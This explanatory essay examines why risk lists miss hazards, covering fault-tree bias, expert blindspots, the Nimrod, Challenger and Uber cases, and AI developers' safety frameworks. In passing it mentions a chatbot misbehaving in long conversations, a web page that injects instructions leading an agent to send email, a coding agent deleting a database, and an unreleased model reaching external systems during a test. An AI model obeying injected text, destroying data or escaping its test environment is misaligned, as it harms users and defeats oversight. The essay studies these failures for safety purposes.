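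Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, ran an experiment to separate these explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and looked separately at which causes people came up with and how they sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse wherever causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the bias, even though the participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like. This suggests that reminding a team that its risk template is incomplete won't help much. The instructions in the original experiment already included such a reminder.

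Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed a rival account in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They suggest that people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little towards what they believe. If a tree has seven categories, each starts with a seventh. If three of them are folded into "all other problems", that category starts with a quarter, even though the causes it now covers previously started with four sevenths in total. Fox and Clemen call this bias partition dependence. They found it in five studies and argue that the older explanations of pruning bias can't fully account for it. Their account also fits another finding by Slovic and colleagues, that people attributed about 30% more failures to the same problems when the tree showed them as two branches instead of one.

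Later work supports the basic effect. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated several related 2003 experiments with 603 Americans. One question from that research asks for the chance that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. Another version asks for the chance that the hottest day will be Sunday, which suggests seven, one for each day. Most of the original results held up, but the effects were weaker, and the experiment that made people choose between two options gave no consistent support.

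Equal division can't explain all of the car results, however. A simple version of the idea is

judged share = *w* × equal share + (1 − *w*) × believed share,

where *w* is the weight people give to equal division. On the full tree, every category would then get at least *w*/7. The students gave mischief only 5.1%, so *w* can be at most 7 × 0.051, or about 0.36. Now compare the two trees. The causes that the shortened tree puts under "all other problems" fill four of the seven categories on the full tree but only one of the four on the shortened one. If people's beliefs are the same, shortening the tree should lower the share they give those causes by *w* × (4/7 − 1/4), which is at most 11.5 points. The students should therefore have given "all other problems" at least 35%, and they gave it 14%. The same calculation for the mechanics gives at least 38%, compared with an actual 21.5%.

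On this model, equal division accounts for no more than about a third of the students' error. Much of the rest is probably a failure to think of the missing causes, which a better layout won't fix. Someone has to supply those causes, but perhaps only by name, because Slovic and colleagues report that people given just the name of a branch could estimate how troublesome it would look in full detail. In a hazard list, a bare heading such as "fraud by users" may be enough to get a hazard considered, provided that someone thinks of writing it.

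### How far expertise helps

Later experiments give a more favorable picture of experts than the 1978 study did. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject still failed to adjust fully for the missing branches, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less. Fox and Clemen also found that partition dependence shrank as people's knowledge of the subject grew. Knowing about probability apparently helps less, since leading experts in decision analysis, whose job is to elicit such estimates from other people, showed the bias too.

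Knowledge of the subject therefore reduces the error without removing it. A good hazard list depends on analysts having the right sort of knowledge. In the last two experiments of *Ease of Recall*, people with less knowledge judged by how easy it felt to recall causes, while people with more knowledge judged by the causes they recalled. An expert's estimate is therefore limited by the failures the expert remembers.

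Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, explains that to build up such a stock, engineers need to see many similar problems and find out each time whether their answer was right. A chess player finds out at the end of the game, but an engineer who approves a fault tree as complete may never find out, because a missing branch becomes visible only if someone else spots it or the failure happens. Strigini points out that experts are good at noticing familiar kinds of omission but can easily miss unfamiliar kinds of flaw. By this reasoning, the mechanics had an unusually good chance to learn, since they see broken cars every working day. A team releasing its first AI agent has few failures of similar systems to remember, however well it knows the code.

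Strigini also distinguishes an expert's warnings from an expert's reassurances. An engineer who says that a system won't be reliable enough may well have seen similar projects fail, but no engineer can have seen enough similar systems run for long enough to know that one will fail less than once in a billion hours. An engineer's warning can therefore deserve attention even when the same engineer's reassurance deserves very little trust.

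### Three ways that knowledge gets in the way

Some kinds of knowledge can make hazards harder to see. People who know how to do something find it hard to imagine not knowing, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In an experiment Pamela Hinds published in 1999, when mobile phones were still new to many people, participants predicted how long beginners would take to learn simple tasks on one, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells online training, participants with more expertise underestimated the time by more.

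Hinds measured time, so applying her result to hazard lists is an inference. Still, a developer who expects a beginner to finish a task in two minutes has little reason to ask what the beginner will try during the next twenty. Beginners press the wrong button, misread a warning, or believe a chatbot's invented answer because they don't know chatbots invent things.

In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and repeatedly estimated what percentage of novices would know the answers. Their estimates got worse as they learned the answers, because learning them gave no new information about what anyone else knew. A developer could watch a few new users instead of guessing what they know.

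Testers who know what a program should do also tend to choose cases that should confirm it works, which is called a positive test strategy. Suppose an airline's booking form accepts between one and nine passengers. Entering 2, 4 and 9 follows this strategy, while entering 0, −3 or the word "two" would be an attempt to make the form fail. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software, with substantial evidence that they favoured positive tests. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) also asked testers to talk aloud as they worked. The testers' comments suggested that they got their ideas about what to test from the program's specification.

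Positive tests do find some faults. If the form charges four passengers for five seats, entering 4 will reveal it. But positive tests won't show what the program does with input that the specification never mentions. Leventhal and colleagues recommend more complete specifications, which is good advice for a booking form but much harder to follow for a chatbot, because nobody can write down everything that users might say to it. Microsoft said that its internal tests would not typically have found the long, intricate conversations that triggered Sydney's misbehavior.

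Familiar tools can mislead in another way. Programmers rely heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), sets of ready-made functions for jobs such as opening a file or encrypting a message. Some of these functions have security traps. *API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018) tested whether 109 Java programmers, 70 of them professionals and the rest students, would notice such traps. Each programmer looked at six short pieces of code, four of which used a function with a known trap. The researchers didn't mention that the study was about security.

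One piece of code changed the date on a web server by passing whatever text the user entered to Windows as a command. A user who typed a date followed by a shutdown instruction would therefore change the date and switch off the server. The programmers had to choose the correct one of five statements about the tool, which was that it might do more than change the date.

The programmers were less accurate on code that contained a trap. Yet they rated it no more difficult and no less familiar than the harmless code, and were just as confident in their answers, so they had no warning to slow down. The difference in accuracy came mainly from functions that handle input and output, such as renaming or deleting a file. With encryption and text-processing functions, accuracy was about the same whether or not there was a trap.

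More experienced programmers did no better at spotting the traps, but this was a weak test of experience. The professionals had programmed for an average of 6.3 years and the students for 5.8, and each person saw only four traps. Brun, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran a better test with 129 Python programmers in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*. The 91 professionals averaged 6.9 years of programming and the students 4.1, and experience still made no difference. The traps reduced accuracy even more than they had in Java.

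The traps had the largest effect in complex code in the Java study, but in simple code in the Python study. Brun and colleagues suggest that Java programmers take more care when code looks complicated, but there were only three highly complex Python puzzles, which could also explain the reversal. The main result is more reliable because it appeared in both languages, with different programmers and functions. Even so, the professionals were solving puzzles online for $50, and would have had more reason to be careful with code they were going to release.

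Oliveira and colleagues say that programmers who call a ready-made function may act as if they were "outsourcing" its security to whoever wrote it. Similarly, a developer who builds a product on another company's AI model may know the model well as a tool but assume that its maker has dealt with the dangers. Many developers on Hugging Face copied the risk section from the original model's card, which would be consistent with that assumption.

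### Too few possibilities, and mostly recent ones

The hazards people think of tend to resemble recent events. The geographer Robert Kates studied people who lived and worked on flood plains, and concluded in 1962 that they were "very much prisoners of their experience". Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses managers thought they should worry about. Slovic and colleagues, who quote Kates, add that people buy much more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and less as the memory fades. Unlike the students with their fault trees, these people were deciding about their own property and money.

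News coverage can have a similar effect. Americans in one study judged murder to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. In a follow-up, two of the same researchers examined two newspapers and found that both had printed far more about murders. Slovic and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the newspapers caused the mistake, since public interest also influences what newspapers print. Similarly, a safety team whose last big incident involved a leaked password will probably list many ways to leak a password but few ways to delete a database.

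A team can also assume it has found every hazard when it has only run out of ideas. In the second experiment of *Ease of Recall*, people who had to generate more reasons for a failure then gave a smaller share to "all other problems". Finding many reasons felt difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there wasn't much left to find. This could happen at the end of a long workshop, when suggestions run out and everyone concludes that the list is finished. The later experiments suggest that experts are less prone to this mistake, because they rely more on what they recall than on how hard it was to recall. But a team working on a new kind of system may not count as expert for this purpose.

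People are generally too sure of such judgements. When researchers ask for a range that has a 98% chance of containing some unknown quantity, the true value falls outside it between 20% and 50% of the time, instead of 2%. Specialists can be overconfident too. In a 1976 study, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way, and each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been as accurate as they thought, and had made their errors independently, the chance of that would have been (1/2)⁷, or one in 128. But engineers with the same training tend to share blind spots, like the teams in the last section, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence of overconfidence than that figure suggests.

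Slovic and colleagues collected examples of what experts had overlooked in real systems. Some involved connections between parts that seemed separate. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables that controlled the safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. In another case, experts failed to foresee how people would respond to flood protection. Dams and levees made floods rarer, so people built more on the flood plains, and average yearly losses went up.

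These examples were picked after the failures happened, so they can't show how often experts overlook such things, and hindsight bias makes the failures look more obvious than they were. But the examples do show what a narrow list can leave out even when every part of the system has its own expert. An AI agent's designers could correctly list the dangers of its email access and its web browser, and still miss that a stranger's web page can contain instructions that lead the agent to send an email.

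### Does optimism shorten the list?

A developer might think of a hazard immediately and still be too optimistic to believe it will happen to this product. Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980) provides the classic evidence of such optimism. Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. They couldn't all be luckier than average, so Weinstein concluded that the group was too optimistic.

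Harris and Hahn (2011) objected that accurate people could produce the same results. Suppose that five people in a group of 100 will get a certain disease, and that everybody knows who they are. The average risk is 5%, so the 95 healthy people correctly say that their risk is below average, and the other five correctly say that theirs is above average. On a scale from −3 to +3, the healthy people might answer −1, since their risk is only slightly below average. Even if the other five all choose the maximum of +3, the group's average is (95 × −1 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.8, which looks optimistic although every answer is right.

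This happens because most seriously bad events are rare and the scale doesn't extend far enough to represent the few people at very high risk. The same arithmetic makes people look optimistic about good events that most of them will experience, so Weinstein's results for good events have the same problem. Real students know much less about their futures than the people in the example, which would make the distortion smaller. Harris and Hahn's objection means that comparisons with the average are poor evidence for optimism about hazards, though it doesn't prove that the students were realistic.

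Studies of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, provide stronger evidence because they compare each prediction with what happened. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their final-year theses. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, which was about a week too short.

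In another of the studies, observers predicted when other people would finish their tasks. They expected later dates than the people doing the work did and paid more attention to how similar tasks had gone in the past, but their predictions were too pessimistic. Outsiders who expect more trouble than insiders do may therefore overestimate it, so a developer can't simply replace its own estimates with theirs.

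None of these studies directly tests whether optimism keeps hazards off a list. Weinstein wrote the list of events himself, so his main result covers only how people rate events that somebody else has named. The planning studies are more relevant. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting, the students talked mostly about how they would get the work done and said little about earlier delays. Students who had to connect their past experience with the present task no longer made overly optimistic predictions. In a second study by Weinstein, students wrote down the factors that affected their own chances. Others who read these lists also became less optimistic, though the bias did not disappear.

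These results fit the idea that thinking of too few problems makes people optimistic. The follow-up to the fault-tree experiment also supports it, since a shorter list of causes made people think the failure itself was less likely. The reverse idea, that optimism makes people think of fewer problems, has much weaker support. To test it, researchers could give engineers the same system to analyse, tell half of them that its early trials had gone well and the other half that they had gone badly, and count the distinct hazards each group listed. If the group told of good trials listed as many hazards but rated them lower, optimism would be affecting only the ratings.

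As with the deleted database, a hazard that was rated too low needs a different remedy from one that was never listed. A company could get a rough idea of which problem it has by checking whether its past failures were on the hazard lists written before release. If most were listed with low ratings, optimism is a plausible cause, but so is pressure to approve the release.

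## Why do dangers known inside a company fail to reach its list?

Developers can miss a danger that someone in their company has already seen, and optimism and gaps in memory can't explain those misses. Suppose a support engineer watches a coding agent delete a database during a customer trial. Several people have to act on that observation before it can affect the release, and any of them may fail to.

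The engineer first has to decide whether the deletion is a safety matter. If the manual tells customers to run the agent on a copy, the deletion may look like the customer's mistake and so out of scope. If the engineer reports it, someone has to take responsibility for it. The safety team may think that permissions belong to the product team, while the product team assumes that the safety team is testing them. Someone with a release due in two weeks may put the problem off until the next version. If it gets onto the list, an analyst who never saw the deletion has to rate it. The executive who signs off may then see it as one of 40 "medium" risks in a one-page summary. The warning can be lost this way without anyone hiding or rejecting it.

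### Hazard H73

A British military aircraft was lost after a hazard reached the list but was then mishandled at several of these points. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

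British rules had required a safety case for military aircraft since 2002. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

Their list included the duct fire as Hazard H73, but Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had not assessed it properly and had left it "Open" and "Unclassified". The company had left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team later rated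 H73 "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case "missed the key dangers", although people had already thought of this one. The ministry had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project while its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. BAE Systems rushed the work. Nearly everyone assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

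Haddon-Cave also called the risk obvious. H73 meets part of the test for obviousness, because the team had written it down before the fire. But with 40% of the hazards open, it may not have stood out. Judging this fairly would require knowing how many of the others were harmless.

### Failures of foresight

The sociologist Barry Turner offered an early general theory of such cases in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976). His wider study drew on 84 British accident inquiry reports, according to the management blog Leadership Reverie (2022). He concluded that large accidents are almost never chance events and that they follow an "incubation period", sometimes years long, in which signs of danger accumulate and nobody puts them together. In *Organizational Disasters*, Choo (2008) describes the same process as a failure of information, in which people filter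 out warning signals or don't recognise them.

One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, the Welsh mining village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Three years earlier, the local council's engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger from waste tipped behind the school. Turner listed the dismissal of outsiders' complaints as a recurring feature of incubation.

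His theory also helps explain why these disasters look so obvious later. Before the accident the problem is "ill-structured", with one piece in a maintenance log and another in a letter of complaint. The public inquiry then turns it into a well-structured problem with a name and a cause. A reader of the inquiry report therefore knows the outcome, as Fischhoff's students did, and also has all the evidence in one document, which nobody had before the accident.

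### The eroded rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and NASA knew that gas had eroded the rings on earlier flights.

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, made this the central case of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called what happened the normalisation of deviance. Each time the rings came back damaged, engineers and managers found an explanation, decided that the joint would still hold, and treated that amount of damage as acceptable from then on. In her account, they were mostly following NASA's rules. She also described structural secrecy, in which the division of work in a large organisation keeps people from seeing what others know, even if nobody conceals anything.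 People shorten reports as they pass them up the hierarchy, and they tend to cut the doubts before the conclusions.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission, had already described this reasoning. Before Challenger's last flight, officials noted that gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius on an earlier flight. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the rings were not designed to erode at all. He argued that if a new bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its expected load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor.

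Feynman found that NASA had loosened its rules for the shuttle's main engines in the same way. At first, NASA certified a part for a given running time only if two samples had run twice that long without failure. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades, the earliest at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. It also stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only complete fractures. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and the cracks became a maintenance problem instead of a flight-safety problem. A hazard can leave a safety list this way without being fixed. Feynman conceded that the new definition might be right if cracks always grew slowly, but he doubted that anyone knew they did.

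In the same report, he says that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000, or about one loss in 300 years of daily launches. But engineers disagreed among themselves about the main engines. A consultant estimated 1 or 2 failures in 100 and NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, while engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, which is closer to the managers' 1 in 100,000 than to the NASA engineers' figure. This fits Vaughan's account, in which engineers shared in the drift, better than one in which only the managers were deluded.

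Feynman collected many of these estimates after the accident, when hindsight could have raised them. But NASA had already argued in writing, in February 1985, that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The shuttle's later record also supports the engineers. By its retirement in 2011, the fleet had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one loss per 68 missions.

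The managers' argument from past success was also weaker than it sounded. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the programme. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was nearly 100%. The safe flights therefore couldn't show which estimate was right, but the damaged rings were direct evidence that the design wasn't working. The Nimrod had a longer record, of 30 years, but the designers had added the duct and the refuelling equipment in stages, the last around 1989, and the aircraft was getting older.

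### Safety work that yields no information

QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case is an example of "probative blindness", the term Rae and Alexander (2017) use in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* for safety work that gives people assurance without good reason. They argue that it occurs in everyday safety work as well as in past accidents.

A little arithmetic shows how it can happen. Suppose that a share *p* of releases have a serious hazard that nobody has dealt with. A review passes every sound release, and it also passes a share *q* of the dangerous ones. The chance that a release is dangerous after it has passed is

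P(dangerous | passed) = *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 90%, the review reduces the doubt only from 10% to about 9%, but everyone involved may feel that the question is closed. If they stop looking for problems as a result, the company would have been safer without the review. QinetiQ's *q* was close to 100%, because its approval couldn't depend on reports it hadn't read.

Auditing the process may not help. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, a former railway inspector told the inquiry that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom examined whether the safety case itself was adequate. A company could instead estimate *q* by planting a known hazard in the material and checking whether the reviewers catch it. It could also count how often reviews have changed or stopped a release.

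### The dispute over safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the task of writing a safety case is part of the problem. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to write one will look for evidence that the system is safe, and can nearly always find some. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, a 2025 paper that summarises her criticisms, lists this confirmation bias alongside the habit of adding assurance after the fact. Haddon-Cave agreed that military safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling" because they did not examine why a hazard might make the aircraft unsafe. The software testers in the last section had a similar habit of mostly choosing inputs that should work, even though they had no document to defend.

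Leveson would rather have regulators require a specific process, and wrote in a mailing-list discussion that following one "is not subject to confirmation bias" (Leveson, 2014). That claim is too strong. The Nimrod team had a safety management plan but didn't follow it. Even a team that follows its plan has to judge how serious each hazard is, and the worst mistake about H73 was misjudging its seriousness.

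Supporters of safety cases reply that a good one should also include the objections to it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want developers to search hard for "defeaters", reasons why the argument could be wrong, and to record each one with its resolution. If a developer claims that a coding agent always asks before deleting anything, one defeater is that users may turn off the confirmation prompt. With this on record, a reviewer can see the objection and check the developer's response. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the idea to an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, and proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

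Recording doubts doesn't help if nobody has to resolve them. H73 was in effect a defeater, a recorded doubt about the argument, and the team signed off even though it was marked for further work. The most important rule is that an open defeater blocks approval until a named person has closed it. The people who write defeaters also share the blind spots of those who wrote the argument, at least when the same people write both.

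The dispute is hard to settle with evidence. Leveson wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson singled out this claim for scrutiny in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Offshore oil would be dangerous under any system of regulation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss the complaint that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They also point out that nobody has shown whether most safety activities work, including safety cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

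Despite the criticism, Haddon-Cave considers safety cases invaluable. He advised renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and giving front-line crews and maintainers a major role in writing them. The last suggestion seems the most useful, because it brings in people who know about the leaks.

### Who works through the consequences of AI research?

No one has published an inquiry into an AI developer's hazard list on the scale of the Nimrod Review, so the evidence from AI comes mostly from interviews and documents. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American universities, nine of them mainly in AI. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had experienced some, but none considered them proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time considering them, and four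 said they spent none.

Concerns came up mostly by chance, in lab meetings or conversations with colleagues, with no formal process for following them up. The interviewees also said that universities reward fast publication and that stopping to think about harm slows it down. Some thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. One saw little reason to worry because the research was meant to reduce a social problem.

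The most revealing answers were about whose job it was to spot dangers. Some doctoral students relied on their supervisors to do it, while several professors thought ethics courses had prepared students to do it themselves. Others trusted their university's ethics board, which checks for harm to the people taking part in a study. US rules bar these boards from considering what the research might do to society. Each group could reasonably believe that another was handling the matter, so nobody took responsibility for it.

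These interviews are several years old, and company staff have customers, lawyers and often a safety team. Do and colleagues suspect that companies have stronger incentives to look for harm. But all the interviewees had some industry experience, and a product launch deadline can be as pressing as a conference deadline.

A more recent review suggests that similar gaps persist among AI developers. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an Oxford-led report, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management for the most capable AI models. They conclude that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They class this as a failure of implementation, meaning that companies broadly agree on what to do but aren't doing it. A literature review can't show how often a particular concern gets lost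 inside a particular company.

Responsibility for dangers can also be unclear between companies. One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third build it into a product, and there is no standard way to record who is responsible for which danger. Ziosi and colleagues warn of blind spots where these parts connect. As a small example, developers on Hugging Face copy risk sections from one another.

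They also describe a practice that resembles NASA's acceptance of eroded rings. Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds over a baseline such as their own last model or a competitor's. If each model is 20% riskier than the one before and the company accepts this each time, the tenth successor will be about six times as risky as the original (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), even though no one approved a sixfold increase.

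### Dangers outside the tracked categories

Safety frameworks with a few fixed categories create another gap, because only concerns that fit those categories get a formal hearing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An employee worried about biological weapons, which the framework tracks, has a clear route for raising the concern, but one worried about voice fraud would have to find another.

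OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers four areas, according to Aesop Academy (2026): cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines a systemic risk as one in which a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Deleting one customer's database would fall far below that threshold. A thousand separate scams probably wouldn't meet it either, whatever their total cost, even though fraud was the largest gap between developers' model cards and recorded incidents.

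A framework's scope can exclude a setting as well as a type of harm. The process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from evading oversight. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal test, eWeek reported.

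Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks are similarly narrow, focusing more on what a model can do than on how people will deploy it. An agent's ability to write code is the same whether or not it can delete a live database, so testing that ability won't reveal the hazard. They also relay a warning that lists of risk categories can look more complete than they are. Because of pruning bias, people who work from such a list will probably underrate the risks it leaves out.

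There is good reason to keep these frameworks short. One of Haddon-Cave's complaints was that trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones in safety cases, and the same could easily happen in a framework that tracked 50 dangers. A company can keep its three or four categories and still put someone in charge of all other dangers, with the authority to take a concern to the people who approve the release.

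### Comparing with organisations that did not fail

Turner, Vaughan and Haddon-Cave all started from a disaster and worked backwards. An organisation that avoids disaster rarely gets an inquiry, so nobody knows how many open hazards are in its files. Suppose 90% of the organisations in Turner's inquiries had ignored an internal warning. If 20% of safe organisations had also done so, ignoring warnings would be a strong sign of danger. If 85% had, it would be nearly useless as a sign, even though the inquiry reports would be the same in both cases.

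Despite this objection, the dated records still show that a known danger can fail to influence a decision, and how that happened at NASA and the Ministry of Defence. But the objection undermines any claim about how often this happens or which companies will fail next.

Feynman also looked at parts of the shuttle that had worked, so his report allows a rough comparison. The main engines performed perfectly on Challenger's last flight, yet their certification rules had slackened much as the boosters' had. So the drift wasn't limited to the part that failed, and it didn't always lead to failure. Feynman found no such decline among the people who checked the flight software, which suggests that drift isn't inevitable even within one organisation under one management.

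Leveson writes in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* that managers' commitment to safety is the most important factor distinguishing organisations with low accident rates from those with high ones. But commitment is hard to measure, and a researcher who knows the accident record may easily see less commitment where there were more accidents.

*A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020) argues that safety science is stagnating for lack of empirical progress and should study ordinary work instead of accidents. At an AI company, a researcher could collect every concern that staff raised about 20 planned releases and record what became of each one before anyone knew which releases would cause harm. Comparing the dropped concerns with later incidents would show how many were false alarms and where in the process the serious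 ones were dropped. Provan and Rae point out on their safety research podcast that organisations don't share their safety cases unless they have to, so outsiders are unlikely to get the data and the company would probably have to run the study itself.

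## What had the developers left out in three software and AI failures?

After a serious failure, investigators can demand a company's safety files, and some companies publish their own account. In the three cases below, these records show what the developer had analysed before the failure and what its staff already knew. One case, Boeing's, comes from aviation, where the rules for safety analysis are much stricter than for AI.

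### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking her bicycle across a main road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and driving software, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

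Uber had very little resembling a hazard list. Its self-driving unit employed over 1,000 people but had no formal safety plan, no safety division, and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations assessed those risks alongside other duties, without experience in safety management. The unit did have rules for its operators, such as a ban on phones, and it limited where and when the car could drive itself.

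The software classified everything it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, got the goal of driving along that lane, but a pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal. The software could still work out from such a pedestrian's movements that she was crossing, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. In Tempe it never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions.

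| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
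| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to wait one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car would only slow gently and sound an alarm. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

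The one-second delay sounds like the worst of these decisions, but it probably mattered less than the failure to predict her path. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. If the brakes had immediately reached the software's limit of 7 m/s², the speed at impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph.

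However, Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, so going from zero to full force would have taken 1.4 seconds. Even without the delay, the car would therefore have hit her at roughly 30 mph. With 4.5 seconds' warning, it could have stopped using about a third of the permitted braking. Uber later ran the crash data through revised software that treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal and kept an object's earlier positions. That version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time, but it included other improvements, and Uber ran the simulation itself.

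The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the investigation, linked the classification failure to the missing crosswalk and said the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report treated object recognition as a separate problem that is hard for any such system. If the final report is right, adding jaywalkers to a hazard list would not have guaranteed that the car recognised one, but it might have led someone to ask what the car would do about a person it couldn't identify.

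Uber relied on the operator to cover every gap in the software, assuming that person would be watching the road. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut operators per car from two to one. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

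People at Uber knew about both dangers. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them. Uber had also caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban in the 11 months to February 2018, even though supervisors seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. The jaywalking omission is like the support engineer's closed ticket, because trainers and operators knew of the hazard but the software's design didn't account for it. Uber had recognised the hazard of distracted operators but rated it too low.

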